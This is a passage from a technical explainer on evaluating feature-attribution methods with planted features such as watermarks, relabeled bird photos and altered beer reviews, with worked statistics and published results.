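An accuracy of 85 percent is therefore weak evidence, especially if the experimenter trains many models and picks the best. At 90 percent, luck is no longer a serious explanation. The experimenter can reduce the role of luck further by switching exactly 40 of the 200 test labels, instead of deciding at random whether to switch each one, so that a model that recognises every animal and ignores the watermark gets exactly 160 right.

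Passing this check shows that the model uses something the edit changed. If the edit left compression traces outside the watermark, the model may be using those instead. The check also doesn't show how much the model depends on the watermark. A model with 88 percent accuracy might follow the watermark only when the animal is hard to recognise.

### A lower bound on the planted feature's share

An attribution share close to 100 percent is correct only when the labels are completely random. When r is above 0.5, the animals are also informative, and no single share is correct. Zhou and colleagues accept any decrease in the share as r rises, but they also use Shapley values to calculate a minimum.

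The calculation treats the planted feature and the original content as two players who together produce the model's accuracy p. Assume that r is at least 0.5. The accuracies are then:

- with neither: 0.5, from guessing
- with the original content alone: at most r
- with the planted feature alone: p
- with both: p

The third line follows from the earlier comparison of animal and watermark. When the watermark is the better cue, adding the animal doesn't raise the best possible accuracy.

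The Shapley value averages a player's contribution over both orders. If the planted feature comes first, it raises accuracy from 0.5 to p, a gain of p − 0.5. If it comes second, it raises accuracy from at most r to p, a gain of at least p − r. The average gain is therefore at least

(2p − r − 0.5)/2

Dividing by the total gain, p − 0.5, gives the planted feature's minimum share:

(2p − r − 0.5)/(2p − 1)

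For a perfect model, p = 1 and the minimum is 1.5 − r. With r = 0.8, the planted feature should get at least 0.7 of the total, leaving at most 0.3 for the rest of the picture. If p is 0.95, the minimum falls to about 0.67.

The planted feature's share is exactly the minimum, 0.7, if the model could use the animal when the watermark is hidden and still be right 80 percent of the time. If the model had learned nothing about the animals, it would be right only half the time without the watermark, and the share would be 1. Both models classify every test picture correctly, so either share could be correct.

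The bound is less useful for models whose accuracy is not much above the cap. At p = 0.8 and r = 0.8, it gives a minimum of 0.5, although a model with this accuracy might ignore the watermark. The calculation uses the accuracy that the two features allow, and either feature alone is enough to reach 80 percent.

It also uses accuracy over the whole test set, while SHAP explains the output for one picture. These are different games, so their Shapley values don't have to agree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues more generally that no attribution method is free of assumptions such as the choice of value function, which assigns a payoff to each set of features. The attribution share is a further departure because it adds up the absolute scores of many pixels, so positive and negative scores no longer cancel. A share below 0.7 at r = 0.8 is therefore a reason to suspect a method, but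 it doesn't prove that the method has miscalculated what it is supposed to calculate.

### Results on bird photographs

In their 2021 image experiments, Zhou and colleagues trained ResNet-34, a common convolutional network, from random weights. To find a hard task, they first trained it on an existing collection of bird photographs and identified the four pairs of species it confused most. They then collected 1,200 new photographs of each of these eight species from Flickr and kept 100 per species for testing. The species were hard to tell apart. For example, a network trained on all eight classified 55 of 100 Forster's terns correctly and mistook 33 for common terns.

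For the main experiment, they trained 100 models, each on a random pair of similar species and one of the five alterations described earlier (blur, brightness, hue, noise or a watermark). They assigned new labels at random and altered only the pictures labeled "positive". In 70 percent of the runs, test accuracy was above 95 percent, which is practically impossible to reach by luck because a model that ignored the alteration would have an expected accuracy of at most 50 percent.

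The researchers computed maps for these accurate models with the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. No method consistently gave the altered region a share close to 100 percent. SHAP came closest, with an average of 69 percent, but its success depended strongly on the type of alteration.

The methods also tended to detect the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the networks learned to look for the watermark and to choose the negative class when they didn't find it. They add that a method like LIME, which hides parts of the picture, can easily hide a watermark but can't easily create one where it is missing. So a map may be misleading about why a model gave a negative answer, such as "no cancer".

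*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a similar asymmetry when it applied attribution methods to the features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from a network's internal activity. The methods located inserted signals of positive or negative sentiment far better than chance, but failed to locate deletions. The setting is too different for this result to confirm the explanation about watermarks, but it suggests that the difficulty of locating missing signals is not limited to photographs.

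Three further experiments varied one condition at a time. The first tracked the attribution share during training. As a model becomes more accurate on random labels, it has to rely more on the alteration, so the share should rise. The rise was clearest for SHAP on watermarks and slight or noisy for the other combinations.

The second varied how visible the alteration was, for example by changing the font size of the watermark. SHAP gave higher shares to more visible watermarks, and the other methods showed no consistent trend. SHAP's trend is the opposite of what users need in practice, since people can find a conspicuous watermark by looking at the photographs and need the most help with faint ones.

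The third experiment varied r from 0.5 to 1 in steps of 0.1, in 120 runs with pairs of both similar and very different species. All the models were more than 95 percent accurate. For watermarks, SHAP's share fell as r rose, as expected. The gradient's share also stayed in the predicted range, but only on pictures with a watermark. For the other alterations, the shares hardly changed with r. They also didn't differ clearly between similar and different species, although the birds themselves should be easier for a model to use when they look very different.

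These results are good evidence that the five methods can miss a feature a model must be using. But they come from one network architecture and one kind of photograph, so they are weaker evidence of which method is best.

### Results on beer reviews

Zhou and colleagues used the same idea for text, with 12,000 reviews from BeerAdvocate. They labeled the reviews at random, so the original text could not predict the labels. They then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A model with an attention mechanism learned this task with more than 97 percent accuracy, but gave the articles only 8.6 percent of its attention. Articles made up 7.9 percent of the words, so they received only 1.09 times the attention they would have received if it were spread evenly.

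They then tested whether attention could distinguish informative articles from uninformative ones. They split each review in the middle and let only the articles in one half depend on the label. In the other half, they changed all the articles to a randomly chosen one. They had trained the eleven models mentioned earlier on the version in which only the articles in the first half depended on the label. They also trained eleven models on each of the other versions, all with more than 97 percent accuracy.

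| Where articles predict the label | Articles | Share of all words | Mean attention | Standard deviation between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole review | informative | 7.9% | 10.3% | 2.4 points |
| First half | informative | 4.1% | 15.9% | 25.7 points |
| First half | uninformative | 3.8% | 5.9% | 4.0 points |
| Second half | informative | 3.8% | 12.0% | 8.4 points |
| Second half | uninformative | 4.1% | 12.6% | 9.3 points |

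When only the second half mattered, the uninformative articles received slightly more attention on average than the informative ones. When only the first half mattered, the informative articles received more, but the large standard deviation suggests that this average depends on very few models. For example, similar figures would result if one model gave the informative articles more than 90 percent of its attention and the other ten gave them about 8 percent each.

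Attention may still be useful to these models. If earlier layers have already combined neighbouring words, a model can get information about an article by attending to the word next to it. But someone reading the attention weights as word scores would look at the wrong word.

Rationale models are designed to avoid this problem. One part selects some of the words and another makes the prediction from those words alone, so the selection must contain something the classifier can use. Zhou and colleagues tested two such models, one that trained its selection with reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) and one that used a continuous approximation. When all the articles were informative, both models selected them almost perfectly, except that the second tended to choose the first few words of the review when it could select only about 7 percent of the words.

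In the harder task, the models selected almost only articles, but they included uninformative ones and missed some informative ones, especially when trained with reinforcement learning. Because a model needs only one informative article to predict the label, it can be accurate even if most of the words it selects are irrelevant. A reader could not tell from the selected words which article mattered.

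### What remains uncertain after relabeling

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) make the strongest criticism of such designs in *AttributionLab*, arguing that even a perfectly accurate network may ignore some of the features the experimenter designed or use others. They trained a network on pictures with informative objects both in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100 percent accuracy on the training data, but their test showed that it used only the objects at the edge. Models that rely on only one corner cause the same difficulty in *XAI-TRIS*.

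A model may use only part of the planted feature. This is a serious problem for scores such as recall, which require a method to highlight everything informative, but it is less serious for the attribution share. If a model recognises a watermark by one letter, a correct map may highlight only that letter, but the share can still be 100 percent because the letter is inside the region. The share only tests for use of some part of the planted feature, which label reassignment makes necessary.

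Zhang and colleagues avoid the uncertainty by setting the network's weights by hand. Their main network counts the pixels of several colours and reports which colour is most common, so every coloured pixel matters equally. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, highlighted the correct pixels but gave some of them positive scores and others nearby, in similar colours, negative scores. Because the weights were set by hand, the mixed signs can't be a correct description of something unexpected that the network learned. However, the network is unlike those that people train on photographs, and they warn that an evaluation based only on designed networks may be biased. They therefore use theirs as a minimum test, which a method can fail but not conclusively pass.

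A second difficulty is that a model may need pixels outside the altered region. Zhou and colleagues describe any attribution outside it as misleading, which is reasonable for an opaque watermark in a fixed place but doubtful for changes in brightness or blur. Suppose each photograph has a uniform brightness, which varies between photographs, and the alteration darkens a patch by 0.1. A patch with brightness 0.45 could then be unaltered in a photograph of brightness 0.45 or altered in one of brightness 0.55. Subtracting the patch's brightness from that of its surroundings gives 0 if the patch is unaltered and 0.1 if it is altered, so a model that uses both regions can always distinguish the two cases.

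The surroundings are a suppressor here, like x₂ in the two-variable example. The weights are 1 and −1, so the gradient correctly gives half of its total to the surroundings, even with completely random labels. The same could happen with blur, because a patch of clear sky looks smooth anyway and a model may need to compare it with the rest of the sky. Such a map is still wrong under the informativeness standard, but it is right by the reasoning of Zhou and colleagues, who expect a share near 100 percent because of what the model uses. The low shares for brightness and blur may therefore be partly due to the test itself. A network could learn to use the surroundings this way, but these networks may not have. An experimenter could check by changing only the surroundings in the test pictures and seeing whether the predictions change.

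The most obvious drawback of completely random labels is that they remove the original task. An experimenter who can accept this could also place new objects on unrelated pictures. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) does this with six kinds of geometric shape on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The scenes don't predict the shape, so the labels don't need to change. Some of the shapes are very small, which makes the test hard for methods with coarse maps. But the same objections apply, since a network may recognise a square by its corners or use the scene to subtract noise.

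In practice, a model can often use real signals as well as a shortcut, but random labels make those signals uninformative. With r between 0.5 and 1, the birds are informative again, but the correct share of attribution is no longer known exactly, and the labels still correlate more strongly with the watermark than with the birds. Before an attribution method is used on a model that matters, Zhou and colleagues recommend training other models that are certain to use a known feature and checking whether the method highlights it.

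The dry run can also provide a reference value for an experiment with real labels. The experimenter trains the same kind of network twice on the balanced set, once to recognise the animals and once to recognise the watermark. The pictures are identical, so brightness and edges can't explain a difference between the two sets of maps. If the watermark's share is 60 percent in the watermark detector and 20 percent in the animal classifier, a share of 40 percent in a confounded model is halfway between the two, although it would look low compared with an expected 100 percent.

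## Checking that the model uses the planted feature

Label reassignment forces an accurate model to use the planted feature. Keeping the real labels does not guarantee this, because a model that recognises the animals well gains little from the watermark. Whether a model uses the watermark may vary between training runs, so the experimenter has to test every trained model for this before computing any attribution maps.

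Zhang and colleagues' network that ignored the central objects is a simple example. They trained it on just two pictures, one for each class. They then split each picture into two, one with only the central object and one with only the object at the edge. The network classified 100 percent of the edge objects correctly, but only 50 percent of the central ones. With two pictures, 50 percent is a single right answer, so the example shows that a network can ignore an informative object, but not that this is common.

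Using attribution maps to check that the model relies on the planted feature would be circular, since the experiment is testing those maps. They can also give the wrong answer. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) considers complete and linear methods, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, and linear if its map for the sum of two models is the sum of their maps. The paper shows that, for such methods, infinitely many pairs of models have the same attribution but respond completely differently when the feature changes.

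Suppose a model has one input, x, and outputs x − x², and the baseline is x = 0. At x = 1 the output is 0, the same as at the baseline, so a complete method must give x a score of 0. It must also give x a score of 0 for a model that always outputs 0, even though a small increase in x from 1 lowers the first model's output and doesn't change the second's.

### Testing on other prevalences

The simplest check is to measure each model's accuracy on test sets with different prevalences. Let A be the accuracy on pictures where the watermark points to the right class (dogs with it and cats without it), and D the accuracy where it points to the wrong one. If the watermark is on a share s of the dogs and 1 − s of the cats, then

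accuracy = s·A + (1 − s)·D

| Prevalence in dogs / cats | Model that ignores the watermark (A = D = 85%) | Model that partly relies on it (A = 95%, D = 75%) | Model that uses nothing else (A = 100%, D = 0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 85% | 91% | 80% |
| 50/50 | 85% | 85% | 50% |
| 20/80 | 85% | 79% | 20% |

The first two models are equally accurate on balanced data, so the evidence that a model relies on the planted feature comes from how its accuracy changes between test sets. That change can be small. Going from 80/20 to 50/50 lowers accuracy by 0.3 × (A − D), so a 20-point gap between A and D produces a drop of only 6 points. Reversing the prevalences doubles the drop. Reporting A and D themselves is better still, and the experimenter can calculate both from the existing test pairs.

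The balanced models serve as a control, so their accuracy should hardly change. If it does, the watermark may be hiding more of one animal than of the other. Clark and colleagues tested all their models on all three versions of the data, and the confounded models did clearly worse once the watermark stopped predicting the class.

This check is the weakest of the three because accuracy changes only when a prediction switches class. If the animals are easy to recognise, the watermark may shift the model's outputs considerably without causing any errors. The check also gives only an average, so it doesn't identify the pictures in which the watermark mattered. It is less reliable for features that weren't planted. If someone tests a model on X-rays from another hospital, the hospital tag changes, but so do the patients and the machines, so a change in accuracy may not be due to the tag.

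### Adding and removing the watermark

A more sensitive check compares the model's outputs for the same picture with and without the watermark. With two classes, the natural measure is the "dog" output minus the "cat" output, both taken before conversion to probabilities. This difference equals the model's log odds for "dog".

We can calculate how large the change should be. Under the same assumptions as in the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, adding the watermark multiplies an ideal classifier's odds by

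a(1 − b) / (b(1 − a))

where a and b are the prevalences among dogs and cats. At 80/20 this is 16, so the difference between the outputs should rise by about 2.8, the natural logarithm of 16. At 60/40 it should rise by 0.8 and at 95/5 by 5.9. In a balanced set it should not change at all. Trained networks are often overconfident, so the exact value matters less than whether the confounded models react much more strongly than the balanced ones.

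The experimenter should report both the average change and the average absolute change. Suppose the watermark raises the "dog" output in half of the pictures and lowers it by the same amount in the other half. The average change is then zero, although the model reacts to the watermark. A balanced model might behave like this if the watermark hides different parts of different animals.

Experimenters should also test both directions, by adding the watermark to cats and removing it from dogs. A model might answer "dog" whenever it detects a dog or a watermark. Adding the watermark to a cat would then always change the answer, but removing it from a dog never would, because the dog is still there. An experimenter who only removed watermarks from dogs and looked at the predictions would wrongly conclude that the model ignores watermarks.

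The experimenter can remove a planted watermark by going back to the original photograph, but removing a feature that was already in the picture leaves a gap to fill, and the model may react to the filling. Zhang and colleagues studied this problem by building a network that behaves unpredictably when a picture contains colours outside its designed range. They ranked attribution methods with the usual tests, which insert or delete pixels and record the output, and compared the rankings with the known correct one. With the unpredictable behaviour, the rank correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.02 for the insertion test and from 0.61 to 0.47 for the deletion test.

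In the 80/20 and 50/50 sets, both versions of a picture resemble training pictures, so this problem hardly arises, but it does arise for the clean model. The 100/0 set contains watermarks and cats but no cat with a watermark, so the model's response to that combination depends on how it generalises.

### The spurious score

In their 2022 study of unknown shortcuts, Adebayo and colleagues summarized the insertion test as a single number, the spurious score. They call the class that goes with the planted feature the "spurious aligned class". The score is the probability that adding the feature to a picture changes the model's prediction to that class, given that the picture lacks the feature and the model originally assigned it to another class. For example, suppose a watermark goes with the class "dog". If the model classifies 200 pictures without the watermark as cats, and adding it changes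 180 of those predictions to "dog", the score is 0.9.

They called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for any of their three planted features (a hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background), and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for all three features and every class. They trained five models with different random starts for each condition.

A picture adds to the score only if the watermark overrides the animal and changes the model's answer. A high score is therefore strong evidence that the model relies on the watermark, but a low score doesn't show that the model ignores it.

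As calculated earlier, an 80/20 watermark rarely changes an ideal classifier's answer when the animals are easy to recognise, so such a classifier could score below 0.1 and count as "normal". The thresholds suit features like the hospital tag, which appeared on every picture of one class and on no others. For weaker associations, the change in output is a better measure.

The thresholds also require enough test pictures. The bone age dataset in the 2022 study has 200 test X-rays. If a model already assigns 40 of them to the aligned class, the score comes from the other 160. With a true score of 0.85, the measured score has a standard error of about 0.03, so a measured score of 0.87 is not clearly above the threshold.

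An unfamiliar patch may also push pictures towards one class for reasons unrelated to the planted association. The experimenter should therefore calculate the same score for the balanced models, and for a neutral patch of the same size in the same place. If a grey rectangle switches as many cat pictures to "dog" as the watermark does, the score is only weak evidence that the model uses the watermark.

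### Models between the thresholds

Adebayo and colleagues give no rule for models that score between 0.1 and 0.85. A model with a score of 0.5 relies on the feature, since adding it changes half of the eligible predictions, so it would be wrong to count the model as normal. But counting it as spurious would judge attribution methods too strictly on the pictures where the feature made little difference.

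The experimenter can leave out models that rely partially on the planted feature and compare only those with very strong or very weak reliance. The experimenter should then fix the reliance thresholds before looking at any maps and report how many models were excluded. The result applies only to these extremes, and a method that separates them may still miss partial reliance, which is probably more common in practice.

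Keeping every model and plotting the watermark's attribution against its measured effect on the output is usually better. A good method should produce a rising line, and the models where the effect is intermediate help show whether it does. The experimenter can also compare individual pictures within one model, but the result is harder to interpret because pictures whose predictions change easily tend to show animals that are hard to recognise, and these may get different maps regardless of the watermark's effect.

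If too few models rely on the watermark, the experimenter can add it to more images in one class, make it easier to detect, or choose a pair of animals that is harder to tell apart. Any of these changes alters the experiment, so the experimenter also needs to retrain the balanced models under the same conditions. Training many models and keeping only the few that pass is riskier, because those few may be unusual in other ways.

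### Comparing models whose reliance differs

An experimenter can sometimes show that one model relies on a feature more than another does, even without being able to say how much either should rely on it. Yang and Kim built their benchmark, BAM, on this idea. Its 100,000 pictures show objects pasted into scenes, and each has an object label and a scene label. They trained one network on the object labels and another on the scene labels, then removed the objects or replaced the scenes with grey.

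| Test pictures | Accuracy of object model | Accuracy of scene model |
|---|---|---|
| Object in scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |

Chance accuracy is 10 percent, so the object model needs the objects and the scene model does not. The scene model may even ignore them, as Zhou and colleagues object, but this comparison only requires the objects to matter less to the scene model than to the object model.

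Yang and Kim also tried to vary the planted feature's importance by degrees. They trained ten scene models, pasting a dog into every picture of one scene class for the first model, two classes for the second, and so on up to all ten. The bamboo forest was always among the classes with a dog. If only the forest has a dog, the dog identifies it. If five classes have one, the dog only narrows the choice to those five, and if all ten do, it gives no information about the class.

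They then measured each model's accuracy on bamboo forests with and without the dog.

| Scene classes with a dog | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with dog (%) | 97 | 98 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 95 | 92 | 93 | 92 | 95 |
| Accuracy without dog (%) | 78 | 77 | 81 | 75 | 78 | 81 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| Drop (points) | 19 | 21 | 15 | 20 | 18 | 14 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

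Yang and Kim correctly describe the drop as generally decreasing, but it looks more like a single step than a gradual decline. The first six models lose between 14 and 21 points, and the other four lose almost nothing. The design was meant to produce ten levels of reliance but seems to have produced two, which illustrates why measured reliance is more useful than intended reliance.

#### The three scores

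Yang and Kim compute all three of their scores from the average attribution inside the object's region, after scaling each map from 0 to 1 and dropping negative values.

The *model contrast score* is this average over correctly classified pictures for the model that depends more on the object, minus the same average for the model that depends less on it. The score should be large and positive.

The *input dependence rate* uses only the scene model. It is the share of correctly classified pictures in which the region gets less attribution when it contains the object than when it shows the original scene. Yang and Kim expect a high rate because the scene behind the object should matter more to this model than the object does. A random choice of region gives a rate of about 50 percent.

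The *input independence rate* uses a patch that looks like a dog but hardly affects the model's output. Yang and Kim made it by adjusting the pixels of a dog until the outputs were almost the same with and without it. The rate is the share of pictures in which adding the patch changes the average attribution in the region it covers by less than 10 percent.

#### Which methods tracked the change

Grad-CAM and TCAV did best on the contrast score. TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example pictures, and it gives one number for a whole class instead of a map. In the series of ten models, the results from Grad-CAM and TCAV closely followed the drop in accuracy. Those from the other methods changed much less, and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the dog's edges in every model.

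The plain gradient and Grad-CAM did best on both input-based rates, which do not apply to TCAV. But the gradient had a low contrast score, so a method can do well within one model and still distinguish poorly between models. The contrast score matters most for users who want to detect shortcuts by comparing models.

Grad-CAM may not do as well on small watermarks. The pasted objects were large, which suits a method with coarse maps, although Yang and Kim report that the contrast score was robust to the objects' size and position. The close match with the accuracy drop is also only limited evidence, because the ten models fall into two groups and a method can get a high correlation just by separating the groups.

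The input independence rate has a different weakness. Yang and Kim count it as a false positive when a method gives the dog-like patch much more attribution than the original region, because the patch doesn't change the output. Most methods did this in over 80 percent of pictures. But a patch can leave the output unchanged because its effects cancel. In the two-variable example, if the label is +1 and the noise d rises from 0 to 3, the output stays at 1, while the gradient times input attributions go from 1 and 0 to 4 and −3. With the negative value dropped, the total attribution quadruples. The gradient alone passes the test because it is (1, −1) in both cases. Under the faithfulness standard, the test may therefore penalise gradient times input and Integrated Gradients for showing two real but opposite effects.

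### Building the model by hand

If the experimenter sets the weights, there is no need to test what the model has learned. Zhang and colleagues built the colour-counting network of *AttributionLab* from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For whole numbers x, the expression

ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

equals 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the version for "greater than 127" from the version for "greater than 126" gives a unit that responds only to 127. Three such units, one each for red, green and blue, detect an exact colour, and later layers count the detected pixels. Pixels of the most common colour count in favour of the answer, pixels of the competing colours count against it, and the background counts for nothing.

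Zhang and colleagues scored the maps with F1, which combines precision and recall, and set the pass mark at 0.5. Many of the results depended on settings that users rarely examine:

- Integrated Gradients passed when its baseline was the true background colour, (20, 20, 20), and failed with black, (0, 0, 0), although the two colours are hard to tell apart by eye.
- LIME groups pixels into segments before scoring them. It passed with two segmentation programs and failed with a third.
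- DeepSHAP passed if the score ignored signs and failed if it took them into account.
- Grad-CAM passed when the test counted only pixels in favour of the answer, which are all it is designed to find.

The failure with the black baseline partly results from the design. Black lies outside the network's set of colours and triggers the unpredictable behaviour described above. The colour detectors are also unusual in responding only within one brightness level of their target on a scale from 0 to 255. A trained network probably responds more gradually. But nobody knows the right baseline for a trained network, so the warning about baselines still applies.

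In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) borrowed the idea of unit tests from software engineering, where each test checks one small piece of behaviour. They paired tables of artificial data with small hand-built networks that each do one thing, such as adding up weighted inputs, letting one feature cancel another, or computing a logical "and". They also trained ordinary networks on the same data for comparison.

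Their most useful finding was an error in Captum, a widely used software library. In one of the hand-built networks, some inputs add the same amount to every class's output and so don't affect the predicted probabilities. DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from a baseline back through the network, should give these inputs a score of zero, but Captum's version had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that Captum applied in the wrong place, and correcting it reduced the error to zero. On the trained networks, the faulty version had an error of only 0.002, so someone who tested only those would probably not have noticed the fault.

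An attribution method's failure on a hand-built network may also exaggerate the problem in practice. When one feature cancelled another, Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-built network and 0.060 on the trained one. In the hand-built network, the cancellation switches off a hidden unit, so the gradient is zero and both features score zero. Lee and colleagues suspect that trained networks spread the cancellation over many units, so some gradient remains.

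Even complete knowledge of a model's computation doesn't determine which attribution scores are right. Suppose that x = 5 adds 5 to the output and a second feature, c, cancels that contribution. Lee and colleagues remove c first and then x, which gives x a score of 5 and c a score of −5. The Shapley value averages over both orders. If x is removed first, neither removal changes the output, so the averages are 2.5 for x and −2.5 for c. Judged against Lee and colleagues' scores, an exact Shapley calculation would count as an error, although it is correct by its own definition.

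The image part of *XAI-Units* uses trained networks rather than networks with known weights, which makes its results harder to interpret. When the backgrounds didn't predict the class, a convolutional network's maps had about 95 percent of their attribution on or close to the object, compared with about 70 percent for a vision transformer (a network that can combine information from distant parts of a picture from the first layer). Lee and colleagues suggest that the transformer attends more to the background. Another possible explanation is that the attribution methods work less well on transformers. Changing the backgrounds in the test pictures and checking whether the predictions change would help to decide between these explanations.

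Both projects acknowledge that hand-built networks differ from trained ones. Hand-built networks are best for finding errors in a method or its software, but they are a poor guide to how often those errors matter in a network trained on photographs.

### Which check supports which claim

| Claim | Sufficient check |
|---|---|
| Training on the confounded set taught the models to use the watermark | Accuracy at several prevalences, for several confounded and balanced models |
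| The output for a particular picture depends on the watermark | The same picture with and without it |
| The watermark can overturn the animal | A high spurious score, well above that of a neutral patch |
| A model makes little or no use of the watermark | Almost no change in output across the test pairs, in both directions |
| A method scores a feature higher in models that rely on it more | Several models with different levels of reliance, measured on test pairs |
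| A method gets the size or sign of its scores wrong | A hand-built model and an agreed definition of the right score |

In a watermark experiment with real labels, every model should at least go through the paired test, because the test pairs already exist and the check requires only two predictions per picture.

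## A full example: the watermark and lightness experiments of 2026

In February 2026, Clark and colleagues published two controlled experiments, one with watermarks on photographs of cats and dogs and one with the lightness of whole pictures. They conclude that attribution follows visual salience (brightness, contrast and edges) far more than what a network has learned about the classes. Their data support much of this, but their main statistic understates the effect of learning, and in some networks the watermark may have scored high because it changed the output.

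### The watermark and the networks

The photographs showed 4,800 cats and 4,800 dogs. The watermark was on 80 percent of the dog photographs and 20 percent of the cat photographs in the confounded set, and on half of each class in the balanced set. It was a Q-shaped logo with a line of text, placed at the top centre of the picture in the main experiment. Placing it at random positions gave much the same results.

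To add the watermark, the researchers inverted the photograph, multiplied it by the logo's grey value g, and inverted the result. A pixel with brightness x, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), therefore becomes

x′ = 1 − g(1 − x)

The grey values were between 0.2 and 0.4. With g = 0.2, a black pixel becomes 0.8, a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 becomes 0.9, and a white pixel stays white. The watermark is therefore easiest to see on dark backgrounds and disappears on white ones.

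For each training set, Clark and colleagues trained 25 small networks with three convolutional layers.

### How much the networks relied on the watermark

The table gives the networks' average AUC on each version of the data.

| Training set | Confounded test set | Balanced test set | Clean test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Clean | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

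The confounded networks did best when the watermark predicted the class and worst when it did not. They did better on clean pictures than on balanced ones because the AUC depends only on how a network ranks the pictures. If none of them has the watermark, its absence pushes all of them towards "cat" by a similar amount and the ranking hardly changes. A network with a fixed threshold between "cat" and "dog" would still classify many dogs as cats.

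We can also use these figures to estimate how much the watermark counted. Suppose that the "dog" outputs for dogs and for cats follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that the watermark adds a constant to the output. Let z be the average difference between a dog and a cat, and δ the constant, both divided by the standard deviation of the difference between a random dog and a random cat. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

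AUC on clean pictures = Φ(z)

AUC on balanced pictures = ½Φ(z) + ¼Φ(z + δ) + ¼Φ(z − δ)

The second formula has three terms because, in a random pair of one dog and one cat, the watermark is on both or neither half the time, on the dog alone a quarter of the time, and on the cat alone a quarter of the time. The confounded networks' results give z ≈ 1.1 and δ ≈ 1.2. With these values, the expected AUC on the confounded test set is 0.928, and the measured AUC was 0.923. So in these networks, the watermark counted for slightly more than the average difference between a dog and a cat.

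The balanced networks did almost equally well on all three test sets. The watermark therefore can't have hidden much of the animals, and it didn't push the balanced networks strongly towards either class.

### Relative importance in the three kinds of network

The researchers then computed attribution maps for 1,440 test pictures, each with and without the watermark. They used five methods:

- Integrated Gradients, with a black baseline.
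- Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients at random points between a baseline and the picture. With a single black baseline, it is a sampled version of Integrated Gradients.
- LRP-ε, the basic form of LRP with a small constant in the denominator to keep the division stable.
- LRP-αβ, which redistributes positive and negative contributions separately and gives the positive ones more weight.
- Deconvolution, which passes a signal back from the output and drops its negative values at each ReLU layer.

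The next table gives the relative importance of the watermark's area, averaged over cats and dogs. The first number in each cell is for pictures with the watermark, and the second is for the same pictures without it.

| Method | Confounded networks | Balanced networks | Clean networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.85 / 1.11 | 1.68 / 1.04 | 2.38 / 1.19 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.83 / 1.11 | 1.67 / 1.04 | 2.32 / 1.18 |
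| LRP-ε | 1.91 / 1.16 | 1.71 / 1.07 | 2.25 / 1.20 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.03 / 1.01 | 1.70 / 0.98 | 3.03 / 1.14 |
| Deconvolution | 1.37 / 1.05 | 1.29 / 1.05 | 1.77 / 1.24 |
| Edge filter | 1.69 / 1.06 | 1.69 / 1.06 | 1.69 / 1.06 |
| Raw image | 1.40 / 0.98 | 1.40 / 0.98 | 1.40 / 0.98 |

The watermark scored only slightly higher in the confounded networks than in the balanced ones, and lower than in the clean ones. If attribution followed informativeness, it should have scored much higher in the confounded networks than in either of the others. In images without a watermark, the place where it would have been should also have scored high in the confounded networks, because its absence is informative, but it scored about 1, the image average.

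Suppression doesn't explain the results any better. It predicts a higher score in the balanced networks than in the clean ones, but every method gave a lower score.

If novelty were the main cause, the watermark should score high only in the clean networks. It scored highest there, but it also scored well above average in networks trained on many watermarked pictures.

The salience explanation predicts a high score in all three kinds of network when the watermark is present and an average score when it is absent, which is the main pattern in the table. In balanced networks, Integrated Gradients scores almost the same as the edge filter. Clark and colleagues therefore favour this explanation, but say they can't completely rule out informativeness and novelty.

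The Integrated Gradients maps responded mostly to whether the watermark had been in the training pictures at all, and much less to whether it predicted the class. Compared with balanced networks, the watermark scored 0.7 higher in clean networks but only 0.17 higher in confounded ones. Salience alone would produce similar scores in all three kinds of network, since the maps were made from the same pictures, so novelty deserves more weight as an explanation.

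This is a poor result for someone looking for shortcuts. The watermark scored higher in a network trained without watermarks than in one that relied on the watermark as much as on the animal.

### How much of the variation each factor explains

Clark and colleagues also calculated R², the fraction of the variation in the scores that a factor explains. Across all three kinds of network, the presence of the watermark explained between 45 percent (Deconvolution) and 67 percent (LRP-ε) of the variation. When they compared only confounded and balanced networks, the training set explained 2 or 3 percent. They take this to mean that the methods have "next to no ability" to tell an informative watermark from an uninformative one.

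These percentages come from pooling the pictures with and without the watermark. Adding the watermark changes the scores so much that everything else explains only a small fraction of the total variation. For Integrated Gradients, the presence of the watermark explains 70 percent of the variation among confounded and balanced networks. The training set explains 2 of the remaining 30 percentage points, or about 7 percent of what is left.

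Even that is too low if we want to know whether a high score on a visible watermark reveals a shortcut, because the remainder still includes the pictures without a watermark. The published averages and standard errors are enough to recalculate R² for the watermarked pictures alone. For each class there are 720 pictures, so the standard deviation is the standard error times √720. For Integrated Gradients it comes to about 0.23, including the difference between cats and dogs. With equal numbers of pictures in two groups whose averages differ by D,

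R² = (D/2)² / ((D/2)² + s²)

where s is the standard deviation within a group. With D = 0.165 and s = 0.23, this is about 11 percent. When applied to the pooled pictures, the same kind of calculation gives the published values of 70 and 2 percent to within a point.

| Method | Explained by presence (%) | Explained by training set (%) | Training set, as a share of what presence leaves (%) | Training set, watermarked pictures only (%) |
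|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 70 | 2 | 7 | 11 |
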